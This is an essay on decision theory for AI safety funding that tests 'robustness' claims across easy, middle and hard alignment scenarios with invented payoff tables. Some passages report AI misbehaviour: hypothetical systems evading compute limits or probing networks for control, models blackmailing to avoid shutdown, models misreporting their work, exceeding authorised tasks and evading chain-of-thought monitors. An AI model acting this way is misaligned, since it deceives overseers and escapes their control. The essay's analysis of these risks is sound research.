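# What it means for an AI safety intervention to be robust across scenarios

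## Choosing interventions without knowing how hard alignment is

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making powerful AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, but the people who fund or do the work still have to choose projects. They often defend a project by calling it "robust", meaning that it is worth doing whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard.

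A claim that an intervention is robust needs to specify the scenarios it covers, because a project can look safe in every scenario listed if the list omits the one in which it does damage. It also needs a baseline, since a project that beats doing nothing may still be a worse use of the money than another project. Finally, it needs a measure, because "helps in every scenario" is a much stronger claim than "helps on average", and "will never look like a bad mistake" differs from both. Two funders who choose these differently can agree on every fact about a project, both call it robust, and still disagree about whether to fund it.

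"Robust" here describes a choice among interventions, which are projects or policies meant to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. In machine learning, the word usually describes an AI system that keeps working under attack or on unfamiliar inputs.

### Alignment difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the difficulty of alignment as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. He compared points along it to building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, and solving P versus NP, an open problem in theoretical computer science. Sammy Martin then turned the spectrum into a scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Martin defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort it takes to guide an AI system's behaviour, objectives and decisions well enough to reduce the risks from unaligned AI. Each level corresponds to the technique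 that would be enough to align transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to reshape society. A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), groups the levels into easy, middle and hard scenarios.

In the easy band, levels 1 to 3, good behaviour in training is good evidence that a model will behave well later. At level 1, a model follows requests in a common-sense way unless someone trains it towards a reckless goal. Level 2 requires reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Level 3 adds Constitutional AI, in which an AI system supplies much of that feedback. Accidents still happen in this band, mostly through carelessness. The follow-up describes an automated research system that tried to get round limits on its processor use and download unauthorised software, because its objective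 rewarded only finishing the research. The system did this openly, and its developers caught it.

In the middle band, levels 4 to 7, good behaviour is no longer sufficient evidence of alignment. Martin assumes that a system aware enough of its situation to earn perfect human ratings has probably learned to produce what raters like, which may differ from what they want. Alignment at level 4 requires scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising work too complex for unaided people to check. At level 5, AI systems help improve those methods. Level 6 adds interpretability, the inspection of a model's internal workings. At level 7, even interpretability fails, and researchers have to learn from experiments on dangerous systems that they can still contain. The follow-up describes a hypothetical factory-scheduling system that produces excellent schedules for as long as anyone checks, while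 it searches the factory's network for a weakness that would let it control more computers.

In the hard band, levels 8 to 10, capabilities jump suddenly, the methods that worked on weaker systems stop working, and developers get one attempt. At level 8, they need to work out in advance a theory of how AI systems generalise from their training. At level 9, they need to abandon deep learning, the neural-network method behind nearly all current AI, and at level 10 no solution exists.

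Three bands are a simplification. Martin guesses that difficulty jumps sharply between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, and the first jump falls inside the middle band. A technique that works at level 5 may therefore fail at level 6, though both count as "middle", and a project that looks good in all three scenarios might not look good at all ten levels. Difficulty also depends partly on what developers build. According to the follow-up, Constitutional AI might be enough for a language model but fail for an equally capable system trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

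### Why difficulty changes which projects are worth funding

Martin makes two claims that together create the problem for a funder. The first is that the easier alignment is, the more misuse matters relative to misalignment. Misuse means people directing an obedient AI system to bad ends, such as a small group using it to seize power. If developers will build transformative AI in any case, the danger of somebody misusing an aligned system doesn't depend on how hard alignment was, while the danger of misalignment rises with difficulty.

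Misuse accounts for a smaller share of the danger as catastrophe from misalignment becomes more likely. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, and *m* the chance of a catastrophe from misuse if alignment succeeds. The total danger is *p* + (1 − *p*)*m*. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 10%. If *p* is 2%, misuse accounts for 9.8 of the 11.8 percentage points of danger, or about five sixths. If *p* is 60%, misuse accounts for 4 points out of 64. The danger from misuse also falls in absolute terms, because a system that obeys nobody is of little use to someone trying to seize power.

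Martin's second claim is that a strategy which helps in an easy scenario can do harm in a hard one. A training technique that is inadequate for the scenario still makes a system appear aligned for a while. It often makes the system more useful and easier to sell too, so the developer goes ahead with less reason to suspect a problem. On Martin's account, such work at best takes effort away from better work, and at worst advances AI capabilities and conceals misaligned behaviour. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, researchers cannot tell which of their colleagues' projects are counterproductive. Martin sums up the resulting dispute as "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities".

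The expected harm from working on a method depends on what would happen without that work. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* argues that if companies are going to perfect a method anyway because their products need it, extra work on it may do little except hide failures. If nobody else would develop the method, or if researchers must master it to reach a better one, the work can be worth doing even where the method is insufficient by itself. Olah advised supporting any method that would otherwise be neglected and that reduces risk in some scenarios. That rule, at least as Martin reports it, doesn't account for scenarios in which the method does harm. The follow-up makes roughly this objection, arguing that someone who thinks alignment is probably very hard may do better to start on the higher levels than to improve the lower ones step by step.

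### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Evidence about how hard alignment is has grown quickly, but it still supports more than one scenario. If it settled which scenario is real, most of the difficulty of choosing interventions would disappear.

Two Anthropic researchers, writing within two months of each other about much the same models, differ in emphasis. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, grants that most current language models are fairly well aligned. If alignment only requires training away faults that people can easily detect, he puts it at the steam-engine end of Olah's spectrum and expects developers to manage. He worries that the hard problems have not arrived yet. People can still read and judge what current models do, and misaligned models have so far been easy to spot because their bad reasons appear in their visible reasoning.

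Hubinger worries most about a kind of training that companies have barely begun, in which a model is rewarded for long-run success in the world, as an AI chief executive would be. Resources and influence help with almost any long-run goal, so this training could select for systems that seek power and hide that they are doing so. In early 2024 he gave this path a 20 to 25% chance of being catastrophic. He used to put the chance of catastrophic misalignment arising from the first stage of training alone, in which a model learns to predict text, at 5–10%, and now puts it at 1–5%.

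Jan Leike (2026) is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model grades the result. Anthropic's scores improved markedly between May and November 2025, and Leike reports that simple additions to the training data reduced what he calls agentic misalignment to essentially zero. The best-known example of this failure is a model blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Leike agrees with Hubinger that aligning superhuman systems is an unsolved problem, but he thinks people need not solve it directly. In his view, they need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the rest of the work.

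Hubinger calls that a very good plan but doubts it is enough, because the automated researcher must be aligned too, and aligning it may require solving some of the hard problems. The two disagree about whether the hard problems begin before or after AI systems can do trustworthy alignment research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of the plan in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They had teams of five AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers also used a test the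 agents never saw to check whether the methods worked beyond the scored tests.

The leading method beat the untrained model on that hidden test for all ten failures, and the selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced human researchers. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the automated figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

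This is good news for the easy scenario, because it shows that measurable faults can be fixed quickly and cheaply. It is much weaker evidence about the hard scenario. Every failure in the experiment had a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Evidence helps distinguish two scenarios only to the extent that it is more likely in one than in the other. An observer would expect success against measurable faults in small models at level 2, and also at level 8 before the sudden jump in capabilities.

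Events at OpenAI are just as hard to interpret. On 28 September 2026 the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. A pessimist will notice that a newer model behaved worse than an older one, while an optimist will notice that the company caught the problem in testing and acted on it.

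The planned remedy can be read in the same two ways. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This would fix the problem if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, it would only make the model appear better behaved, which is the outcome Martin warns about.

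OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports mixed results. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and disputes these results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He argues that equal scores mean alignment has worsened, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

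Awareness of a test does not always make a model look better than it is, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published after the GPT-6.2 system card, describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI nonetheless treats all its measurements as proxies, and says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

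### Deep uncertainty

People choosing AI safety interventions face deep uncertainty, meaning that they cannot agree on, or justify, one set of probabilities for the scenarios. An insurer does not know which houses will burn next year, but it has records from which competent analysts would calculate about the same rate. Nobody has such records for the alignment of systems more capable than people.

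*How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates the disagreement with four probability curves over the ten levels. The first, which the article associates with the stated views of many AI companies, puts most of the probability on the easy levels and a little on the very hard ones. The second spreads it more widely, as some companies and many safety organisations do. The third, typical of people who want a pause in AI development, puts most of it at the hard end. The fourth has two peaks, one at the fairly easy levels and one at the very hard levels. Each curve leads to a different research budget, and the evidence of the past two years is compatible with all of them.

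A funder who waits until it is clear how hard alignment is may find that projects that would have helped earlier no longer do. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI policy with climate policy and public health, where officials also act under deep uncertainty. They point out that closing borders in an epidemic works best early, when information is poorest, and may achieve nothing by the time the facts are known. They expect some AI harms to follow the same course.

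The usual way to choose under risk is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Under deep uncertainty, people disagree about the probabilities and so get different totals. Much of the appeal of a "robust" project is the prospect of funding it without settling that disagreement.

### A table of payoffs

Checking such a promise requires figures. Those below are invented, and are there only so that the definitions of robustness can be compared on the same case. Each row assumes that the whole budget is spent on one intervention. Each entry is a payoff, the value that the intervention adds in a given scenario compared with the baseline of doing nothing. The units are arbitrary but the same throughout, so 10 is worth twice as much as 5. A negative number means that doing nothing would have been better.

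| Intervention | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment training methods | 2 | 10 | −4 |
| Readiness to halt development | −3 | 3 | 12 |
| Safeguards against seizure of power | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Outside audits | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Alignment training methods add only 2 in the easy scenario, where companies would get most of the way to success without help. They add 10 in the middle scenario, where success is possible but far from assured and better methods can decide the outcome. In the hard scenario they subtract 4 because, according to Martin's second claim, they fall short and hide the problem.

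Readiness to halt development means having the legal powers, technical means and agreements in place to stop the most advanced AI projects. If alignment is easy, it would probably delay a safe and useful technology, so it scores −3. It scores a moderate 3 in the middle scenario because a halt would give leading developers time to put known solutions into practice. In the hard scenario, no research programme will be ready soon enough and stopping is the main way left to avoid disaster, so it scores 12, the largest number in the table.

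Safeguards against seizure of power limit what any small group could do with AI systems that obey it. Their payoffs of 9, 5 and 0 follow the same arithmetic as the misuse payoffs above. The payoff is 0 in the extreme case where nobody can make the systems obey, because restricting who may give orders then offers no protection.

Outside audits, in which people independent of the developer inspect its systems and practices, score 3 in every scenario. They catch careless mistakes if alignment is easy and some hidden faults if it is moderately difficult. If it is hard, they help document the danger, which strengthens the case for stopping. The score for the hard scenario is the most open to dispute. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* warns that at high levels of difficulty even realistic simulations and interpretability tools may give false security, and a reader who accepts that warning could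 reasonably make the score negative.

The payoffs measure what effort achieves at a given level of difficulty. The danger that remains also depends on how much effort people make. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has written that existential risk from misalignment could be brought down to 7%, given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. An estimate like that combines a view about difficulty with a view about how hard people will try.

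An intervention's payoffs depend on the baseline, even when the facts about the intervention stay the same. Suppose the money for outside audits would otherwise go to alignment training methods. Subtracting the first row of the table from the last gives audits a payoff of +1 in the easy scenario, −7 in the middle one and +7 in the hard one. Audits therefore help in every scenario compared with doing nothing, but are worse than this alternative in the middle scenario.

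Someone who knew how hard alignment is could choose the best intervention for that scenario and would not need a robust one. The best choice would be safeguards against seizure of power if alignment is easy, training methods if it is moderately hard, and readiness to halt if it is hard. Outside audits are the only intervention in the table that helps in every scenario, though they are not the best choice for any of them.

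## Better in every scenario: dominance

People who say that a project helps whether alignment is easy or hard are claiming dominance, the most demanding meaning of "robust". Write *v*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of option *a* in scenario *s*. Option *a* dominates option *b* if

*v*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *v*(*b*, *s*) in every scenario *s*, and *v*(*a*, *s*) > *v*(*b*, *s*) in at least one.

*a* dominates *b* if it is never worse than *b* and is better in at least one scenario. The dominance is strict if *a* is better in every scenario and weak if the two tie in at least one.

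Most decision theorists accept that one should prefer a dominant option, at least under conditions discussed below. The reason, as Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, is that such an option has at least one advantage over its rival and no disadvantage.

### Better than nothing, or better than the alternatives

In the payoff table, doing nothing scores 0 in every scenario. Outside audits score 3 in every scenario, so they strictly dominate doing nothing. Safeguards against seizure of power score 9, 5 and 0, so they weakly dominate doing nothing. Alignment training methods and readiness to halt don't dominate it, because the first scores -4 in the hard scenario and the second scores -3 in the easy one.

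The claim that an intervention dominates the other interventions is much stronger, and it isn't true of any of the four in the table. Training methods, readiness to halt and safeguards are each the single best option in one scenario, so nothing can dominate them. Audits are not the best option in any scenario, but nothing dominates them either, because they beat training methods and readiness to halt if alignment is easy and beat safeguards if it is hard.

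An option that dominates all its rivals must be best, or tied for best, in every scenario. Such options will be rare because different levels of alignment difficulty favour different projects, which is largely why people argue about how difficult alignment is. When someone defends an AI safety project as good in every scenario, they can usually mean only that it beats doing nothing.

A project that fails even this test may still be worth funding. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* defends research on Constitutional AI as a good bet, although the research could do harm if alignment is hard. That defense requires some view of how likely the different scenarios are.

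### The argument premise by premise

"It helps whether alignment is easy or hard, so fund it" sounds complete, but it leaves several premises unstated. In full, the argument runs:

1. The intervention does some good if alignment is easy.
2. It does some good if alignment is hard.
3. "Easy" and "hard" cover every case, and the intervention does good throughout each.
4. Funding the intervention does not change whether alignment is easy or hard.
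5. So funding the intervention is better than doing nothing.
6. No other use of the money would be better.
7. So a funder should fund it.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the particular project, so evidence about that project can support or undermine them. Premise 6 is a separate comparison, and dominance cannot support it for any of the four interventions in the table because none of them dominates another. A funder who accepts step 5 therefore still needs another reason to choose audits over safeguards.

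Premises 3 and 4 are easier to overlook. Premise 3 is about how the speaker has divided up the possibilities, and premise 4 is about whether the project changes those possibilities.

### How the scenarios are divided

Outside audits get a single score in the hard scenario, but they could either expose the danger or hide it. *Ten Levels* describes a hard scenario in which deceptive behaviour looks the same as good behaviour under outside evaluation, adversarial testing and interpretability, so an auditor would give a dangerous system a clean report.

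Suppose the hard scenario splits into two equally likely cases. In one, dangerous systems show visible warning signs, and audits have a value of 8 because they document the danger. In the other, the systems show no warning signs, and audits have a value of −2 because a clean report gives false assurance.

| Option | Easy | Middle | Hard, with warning signs | Hard, without warning signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
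| Outside audits | 3 | 3 | 8 | −2 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two halves still average 3, so the new table is consistent with the old one. But audits no longer dominate doing nothing, because they now do harm in one scenario.

The original 3 was an expected value that assumed the two halves were equally likely. If *q* is the chance that a hard scenario comes without warning signs, the average payoff is 8(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 8 − 10*q*, which is negative when *q* exceeds 80%. Someone who thinks that very capable deceptive systems would almost always hide successfully could put *q* that high, and would then reject premise 2. The claim that audits help in every scenario therefore depends on a probability, though it seemed not to because the 3 in the table already included one.

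Merging scenarios can make an option dominant, because a large gain in one can outweigh a loss in another when the two are averaged. Dividing a scenario can end dominance by exposing such a loss, but it can't create dominance, since an option that is at least as good in every part is already at least as good on average. Advocates of a project can therefore show dominance more easily with a short list of scenarios, whether or not they chose the list for that reason.

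Splitting a scenario into two with identical payoffs doesn't affect dominance, but it can change the recommendations of rules that people might use when no option dominates. One old rule, which Gustafsson calls the Laplace Rule, gives every scenario an equal probability and picks the option with the highest average payoff. Applied to the three scenarios in the original table, it favours safeguards, which average about 4.7, over readiness to halt, which averages 4. If we divide the hard alignment scenario into two with the same payoffs, perhaps according to which country builds the system, the rule gives hard alignment half the probability instead of a third. The average for readiness to halt then rises to 6 and the average for safeguards falls to 3.5, so the rule favours readiness to halt even though nobody has learned anything about alignment.

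Gustafsson proves that this problem extends well beyond the Laplace Rule. Suppose two options have payoffs (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two states. A chooser with no reason to think either state likelier should rank them equally. Splitting the second state into two copies changes the payoffs to (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If copying a state makes no difference, the options are still equal. A third option, (2, 2, 1), differs from (1, 2, 2) only by a swap of the first and last payoffs, so those two are equal as well. All three options should then be equal, but (2, 2, 1) dominates (2, 1, 1).

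The assumptions in this reasoning can't all hold. Gustafsson argues that four of them are plausible: dominance matters, swapping equally credible states makes no difference, preferences are transitive, and adding an option doesn't change how the others rank. He concludes that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities is sensitive to how people divide the states. A funder who wants to choose among the four interventions without probabilities therefore has to defend a particular list of scenarios.

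Gustafsson considers one principled way to draw up such a list, which is to separate two states whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He doubts it would help much, because it would probably produce an enormous number of states. Few projects would then qualify as dominant, since almost any grant could do harm in some sufficiently detailed scenario, such as one in which the money draws a researcher away from a more important discovery.

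A funder can use a more modest standard and split a scenario wherever a known mechanism could turn the project's effect from good to bad. False assurance from audits meets that standard, since the safety literature describes how it would happen. The researcher's missed discovery does not, unless someone can explain why this grant is more likely to prevent a discovery than to cause one.

### Whether the choice changes the scenario

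The sure-thing principle is a well-known early version of the argument for funding what helps either way. The statistician L. J. Savage, who named the principle, illustrated it in 1954 with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would, so he concludes that he should buy now.

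The principle as Savage stated it can fail. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, credits the mathematician Colin Blyth with the first demonstration and finds a later counterexample by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey particularly clear. Jeffrey made the election one for mayor and supposed that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman expects the Democrat to be a disaster for the city. Buying would be a good deal after the election whoever had won, but it could be a terrible one beforehand because it makes the disaster more likely.

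The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who makes the same mistake. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he decides not to study. Titelbaum (2022), in *Decision Theory*, adds numbers to the story. Passing is worth 18 with study and 20 without, and failing is worth −5 with study and −3 without. Not studying is better by 2 whether he passes or fails. But passing is worth 23 more than failing, so studying is the better choice if it raises his chance of passing by more than 2/23, or about nine percentage points.

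According to Pearl, dominance reasoning about two acts is valid provided that each scenario has the same probability whichever act the person carries out. An act's expected value is the average of its payoffs weighted by the probabilities of the scenarios, and this condition gives both acts the same weights. Without it, an act can have the higher payoff in every scenario and still have the lower expected value.

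This could happen with an AI safety intervention. Suppose the future is worth 100 if alignment is easy, 60 if moderately hard and 10 if hard. The intervention adds 3 to that value in each scenario but also moves ten percentage points of probability from the easy scenario to the hard one.

| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of the future without the intervention | 100 | 60 | 10 |
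| Value of the future with the intervention | 103 | 63 | 13 |
| Change in probability (percentage points) | −10 | 0 | +10 |

The intervention adds 3 whichever scenario occurs. But it also shifts 10 percentage points of probability from the easy future to the hard one, which lowers the expected value by 0.10 × (100 − 10) = 9. The net effect is 3 − 9 = −6.

With starting probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, for example, the expected value falls from 61 to 55. The loss is the same for any other starting probabilities, as long as the easy scenario starts with at least 10%. A shift of only three and a third percentage points would cancel the whole benefit.

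This intervention has payoffs of 3, 3 and 3, the same as outside audits. A payoff table lists what a project adds within each scenario, so it cannot show whether the project makes a worse scenario more likely. Audits might make one more likely if clean reports reassured investors and governments, and developers responded by building more capable systems before anyone knew how to align them.

The error can also make a good project look bad. An intervention that makes the outcome 3 points worse in every scenario, but shifts ten percentage points of probability from the hard scenario to the easy one, gains 6 points overall. Titelbaum describes Jeffrey's example of a country deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. If the country arms, war is worth −100 and peace is worth 0. If it doesn't, war is worth −50 and peace is worth 50. Not arming is therefore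 better by 50 whether or not there is a war. But a believer in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10% if the country arms and 80% if it doesn't, which gives arming an expected value of −10 and not arming −30.

In both cases, the act causes the scenario to change. Pearl argues that a mere correlation between act and scenario does not undermine the dominance argument. Suppose that funders support audits mainly after seeing alarming test results. An outsider who hears of a new grant then has some evidence that alignment is hard, but the grant has not made alignment any harder, so the dominance argument still holds.

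Philosophers disagree about correlation, and their standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected a person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person also to take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes gains a thousand dollars whatever the prediction was, yet people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, agree but use counterexamples to argue that the causal version of the dominance principle is false. Ordinary causation matters more to someone funding AI safety, because grants and policies are often meant to change what developers build and when.

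If we group scenarios by how they appear, an intervention can also seem to improve every group when it only changes which futures we put in each. Pearl discusses a medical version called stage migration, in which better detection moves people from the group labelled healthy to the group labelled ill. Average survival rises in both groups, though nobody's treatment has improved. Suppose three equally likely futures are worth 100, 40 and 10, and that without audits the first two look easy and the third looks hard. The easy group averages 70 and the hard group 10. If audits show that the middle future belongs in the hard group, the averages become 100 and 25. Both have risen, but the average over all three futures is still 50.

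### Is alignment difficulty a fixed fact?

Premise 4 holds if alignment difficulty is a fact about the technology that nobody's choices can alter. Martin defines difficulty as complexity and effort, which can be read this way. Difficulty is then like the height of a mountain: better equipment improves a climber's chance of reaching the top but doesn't lower the mountain. Research money likewise changes how well people do at a given level of difficulty, and that effect belongs in the payoffs.

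People often call alignment hard when they mean it will take more time and effort than will be available. Difficulty in this sense depends on when developers build transformative AI. A problem that needs thirty years of research is hopeless if they build it in five years and may be manageable if they build it in forty. A project that delays or hastens development therefore changes how likely each scenario is, and premise 4 fails.

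Even the effort required for alignment depends on the kind of system. *Ten Levels* suggests that more capable systems may need more advanced techniques. In 2023, Martin placed GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3 and imagined that its successor might need level 5. He also notes that people disagree about how capable an aligned system must be before it can reduce the danger from other AI. If a fairly modest system could do so, perhaps by automating alignment research, developers might not have to align anything stronger first. A policy that affects which system they build first would then also affect how hard it is to align.

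The condition therefore holds if difficulty is defined narrowly, as the effort needed to align a specified kind of system, regardless of who builds it or when. Anyone using that definition has to count all effects on timing and on the choice of system in the payoffs.

Decision theorists have a general way to do this. They define the scenarios by facts that the chooser cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by David Lewis, who divided the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses". Each one specifies how the things a person cares about depend causally on what that person does. For audits, one hypothesis might include the claim that clean reports leave developers' pace unchanged, and another the claim that clean reports speed developers up. The funder's decision doesn't affect which hypothesis is true, so premise 4 holds.

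The harm then appears in the payoffs. In the scenario where clean reports would speed developers up, the payoff for audits has to include the worse prospects that follow. In the worked case it would be −6 instead of 3, so audits would no longer dominate doing nothing. Redrawing the scenarios makes the reasoning valid, but a project that makes matters worse in some circumstances still won't dominate doing nothing. Redrawing them may also be hard. Titelbaum reports Jeffrey's worry that people may sometimes be unable to identify any states that are independent of their acts.

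### Choosing without probabilities

Where the conditions do hold, dominance has a great advantage under deep uncertainty. If the chance *p*(*s*) of each scenario is the same whichever option the funder picks, the difference between the expected values of *a* and *b* is

Σ *p*(*s*) × [*v*(*a*, *s*) − *v*(*b*, *s*)],

where Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. If *a* strictly dominates *b*, every bracket is positive, so the total is positive for any probabilities at all. A funder who is 90% sure that alignment is easy and one who is 90% sure that it is hard can both accept the result, and neither has to persuade the other. Weak dominance gives slightly less. Someone certain that alignment is hard would expect safeguards against seizure of power to add nothing, though they would not expect a loss.

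Checking for dominance also requires less precise payoffs than calculating an expected value. The funders only need to agree on which option is better in each scenario. They can disagree about how much better it is, or about how a gain in an easy scenario compares with a gain in a hard one.

These advantages are easiest to obtain when the options are two versions of the same project. Suppose a funder is comparing the outside audits in the table with a design that costs the same but lets auditors see only the finished system and none of the developer's training records. If the second design scores 2, 1 and 1, and affects developers' plans in the same way as the first, the funder can reject it without any opinion about how hard alignment is. The result should still hold when the scenarios are divided more finely, as long as wider access never makes an audit less accurate or a clean report more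 misleading. No similar assumption is available for comparing audits with safeguards against seizure of power, because they work so differently.

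## Positive expected value when the probabilities are unknown

Readiness to halt development fails the dominance test because it does harm if alignment is easy. A funder might still think the benefit is worth the risk, but judging that requires a view on how likely each scenario is. Under deep uncertainty nobody can defend exact probabilities, but people might still be able to agree on a range, such as a 15% to 60% chance that alignment is hard. An intervention has robustly positive expected value if its expected value is above the baseline for every combination of probabilities in the range.

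### The lowest expected value

Under a probability assignment *p*, the expected value of option *a*, its probability-weighted average payoff, is

*E*ₚ(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*).

The credible set is the collection of probability assignments that the evidence does not rule out. Option *a* has robustly positive expected value compared with a baseline *b* if

*E*ₚ(*a*) − *E*ₚ(*b*) > 0 for every *p* in the credible set.

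When the baseline is doing nothing, which scores 0, a funder only has to check that the lowest expected value of *a* over the set is above zero.

Suppose the set contains every assignment that gives each of the three scenarios a probability between 0.15 and 0.6. An intervention's expected value is lowest when its worst scenario has probability 0.6, its best has 0.15 and the other has 0.25. For readiness to halt, this lowest value is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 12 = 0.75.

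| Intervention | Least favourable probabilities (easy, middle, hard) | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment training methods | 0.25, 0.15, 0.6 | −0.4 | 5.9 |
| Readiness to halt development | 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Safeguards against seizure of power | 0.15, 0.25, 0.6 | 2.6 | 6.65 |
| Outside audits | any | 3 | 3 |

Readiness to halt passes even though it does harm in the easy scenario. At its least favourable probabilities, a 15% chance of gaining 12 offsets the 60% chance of losing 3 in the easy scenario, and a small gain in the middle scenario makes the expected value positive. Alignment training methods fail because their expected value is slightly negative when hard alignment has a probability of 60% and the middle scenario only 15%.

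The result depends on the baseline, as it did for dominance. If the money for audits would otherwise go to training methods, the lowest expected gain from audits is −2.9, so audits fail the test.

### How wide the set should be

The next table gives the lowest expected value of each intervention as the limits on each scenario's probability widen.

| Limits on each probability | Training methods | Readiness to halt | Safeguards | Audits |
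|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exactly one third | 2.67 | 4 | 4.67 | 3 |
| 0.15 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.35 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 0.15 to 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | −1.4 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 0 to 1 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

If the set has only one probability assignment, the test uses ordinary expected value, as in the top row. If the set has every possible assignment, it includes certainty that the worst scenario will happen, so the lowest expected value is the lowest payoff. An intervention then passes only if it strictly dominates the baseline, and only audits do. Safeguards score exactly 0 in the bottom row because they only weakly dominate doing nothing.

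Between these extremes, whether training methods and readiness to halt pass depends on the set of probabilities the analyst chooses. With a lower limit of 0.15 on each scenario's probability, training methods pass if the upper limit is at most about 0.53 and fail if it is higher. A funder has no basis in current knowledge about alignment for choosing an upper limit of 0.5 rather than 0.6.

The set could include the view of every well-informed person. Some of those people are close to certain that alignment is easy and others that it is hard, so the set would be nearly as wide as the one in the bottom row. Leaving out the most confident views would make it narrower, but the funder would have to justify discounting them, which would reopen the dispute the set was supposed to avoid. Giving every scenario equal probability doesn't help either, since the result depends on how people divide the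 scenarios.

Someone defending training methods would therefore tell a funder more by stating the tipping point than by calling the project robust. The funder could then ask whether a 53% chance of hard alignment is believable, which is easier to discuss than exactly which probabilities belong in the set.

### Choosing among several options

Three of the four interventions pass with limits of 0.15 and 0.6, and the test doesn't determine which to fund. The usual extension is the maximality rule, under which a chooser rejects an option only if another available option has a higher expected value under every assignment in the set. All remaining options are permissible.

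In the table, maximality rules out only doing nothing. Audits have a lower expected value than safeguards under many probability assignments, but a higher one (3 compared with 2.6) when hard alignment has a 60% chance and easy alignment 15%. Training methods are also permissible, although they failed the earlier test. When the middle scenario has a 60% chance and the easy one 15%, their expected value is 5.3, compared with 4.35 for both safeguards and readiness to halt. A project can therefore be permissible even if it isn't reliably better than doing nothing.

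A more decisive rule is to pick the option with the highest worst-case expected value. This rule selects audits, whose lowest expected value is 3. But it evaluates each option under the probabilities least favourable to that option, so the comparison between audits and safeguards doesn't reflect how often one beats the other. The choice also depends on how wide the set of probabilities is. With an upper limit of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the lowest expected value for safeguards rises to 3.1 and the rule selects them.

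### Cluelessness

The payoffs in these tables are exact numbers, and the only uncertainty is about which scenario is real. Actual projects also have indirect effects that nobody can list, and those effects may matter more than the intended ones to anyone who cares about the distant future.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where a person choosing between two acts has some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. A funder deciding whether to support outside audits could be in this position. The audits might start a habit of openness that makes later agreements between rival developers possible, or they might reassure governments that would otherwise have acted. Both effects are systematic, so the funder can't dismiss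 them as noise that is as likely to help as to harm.

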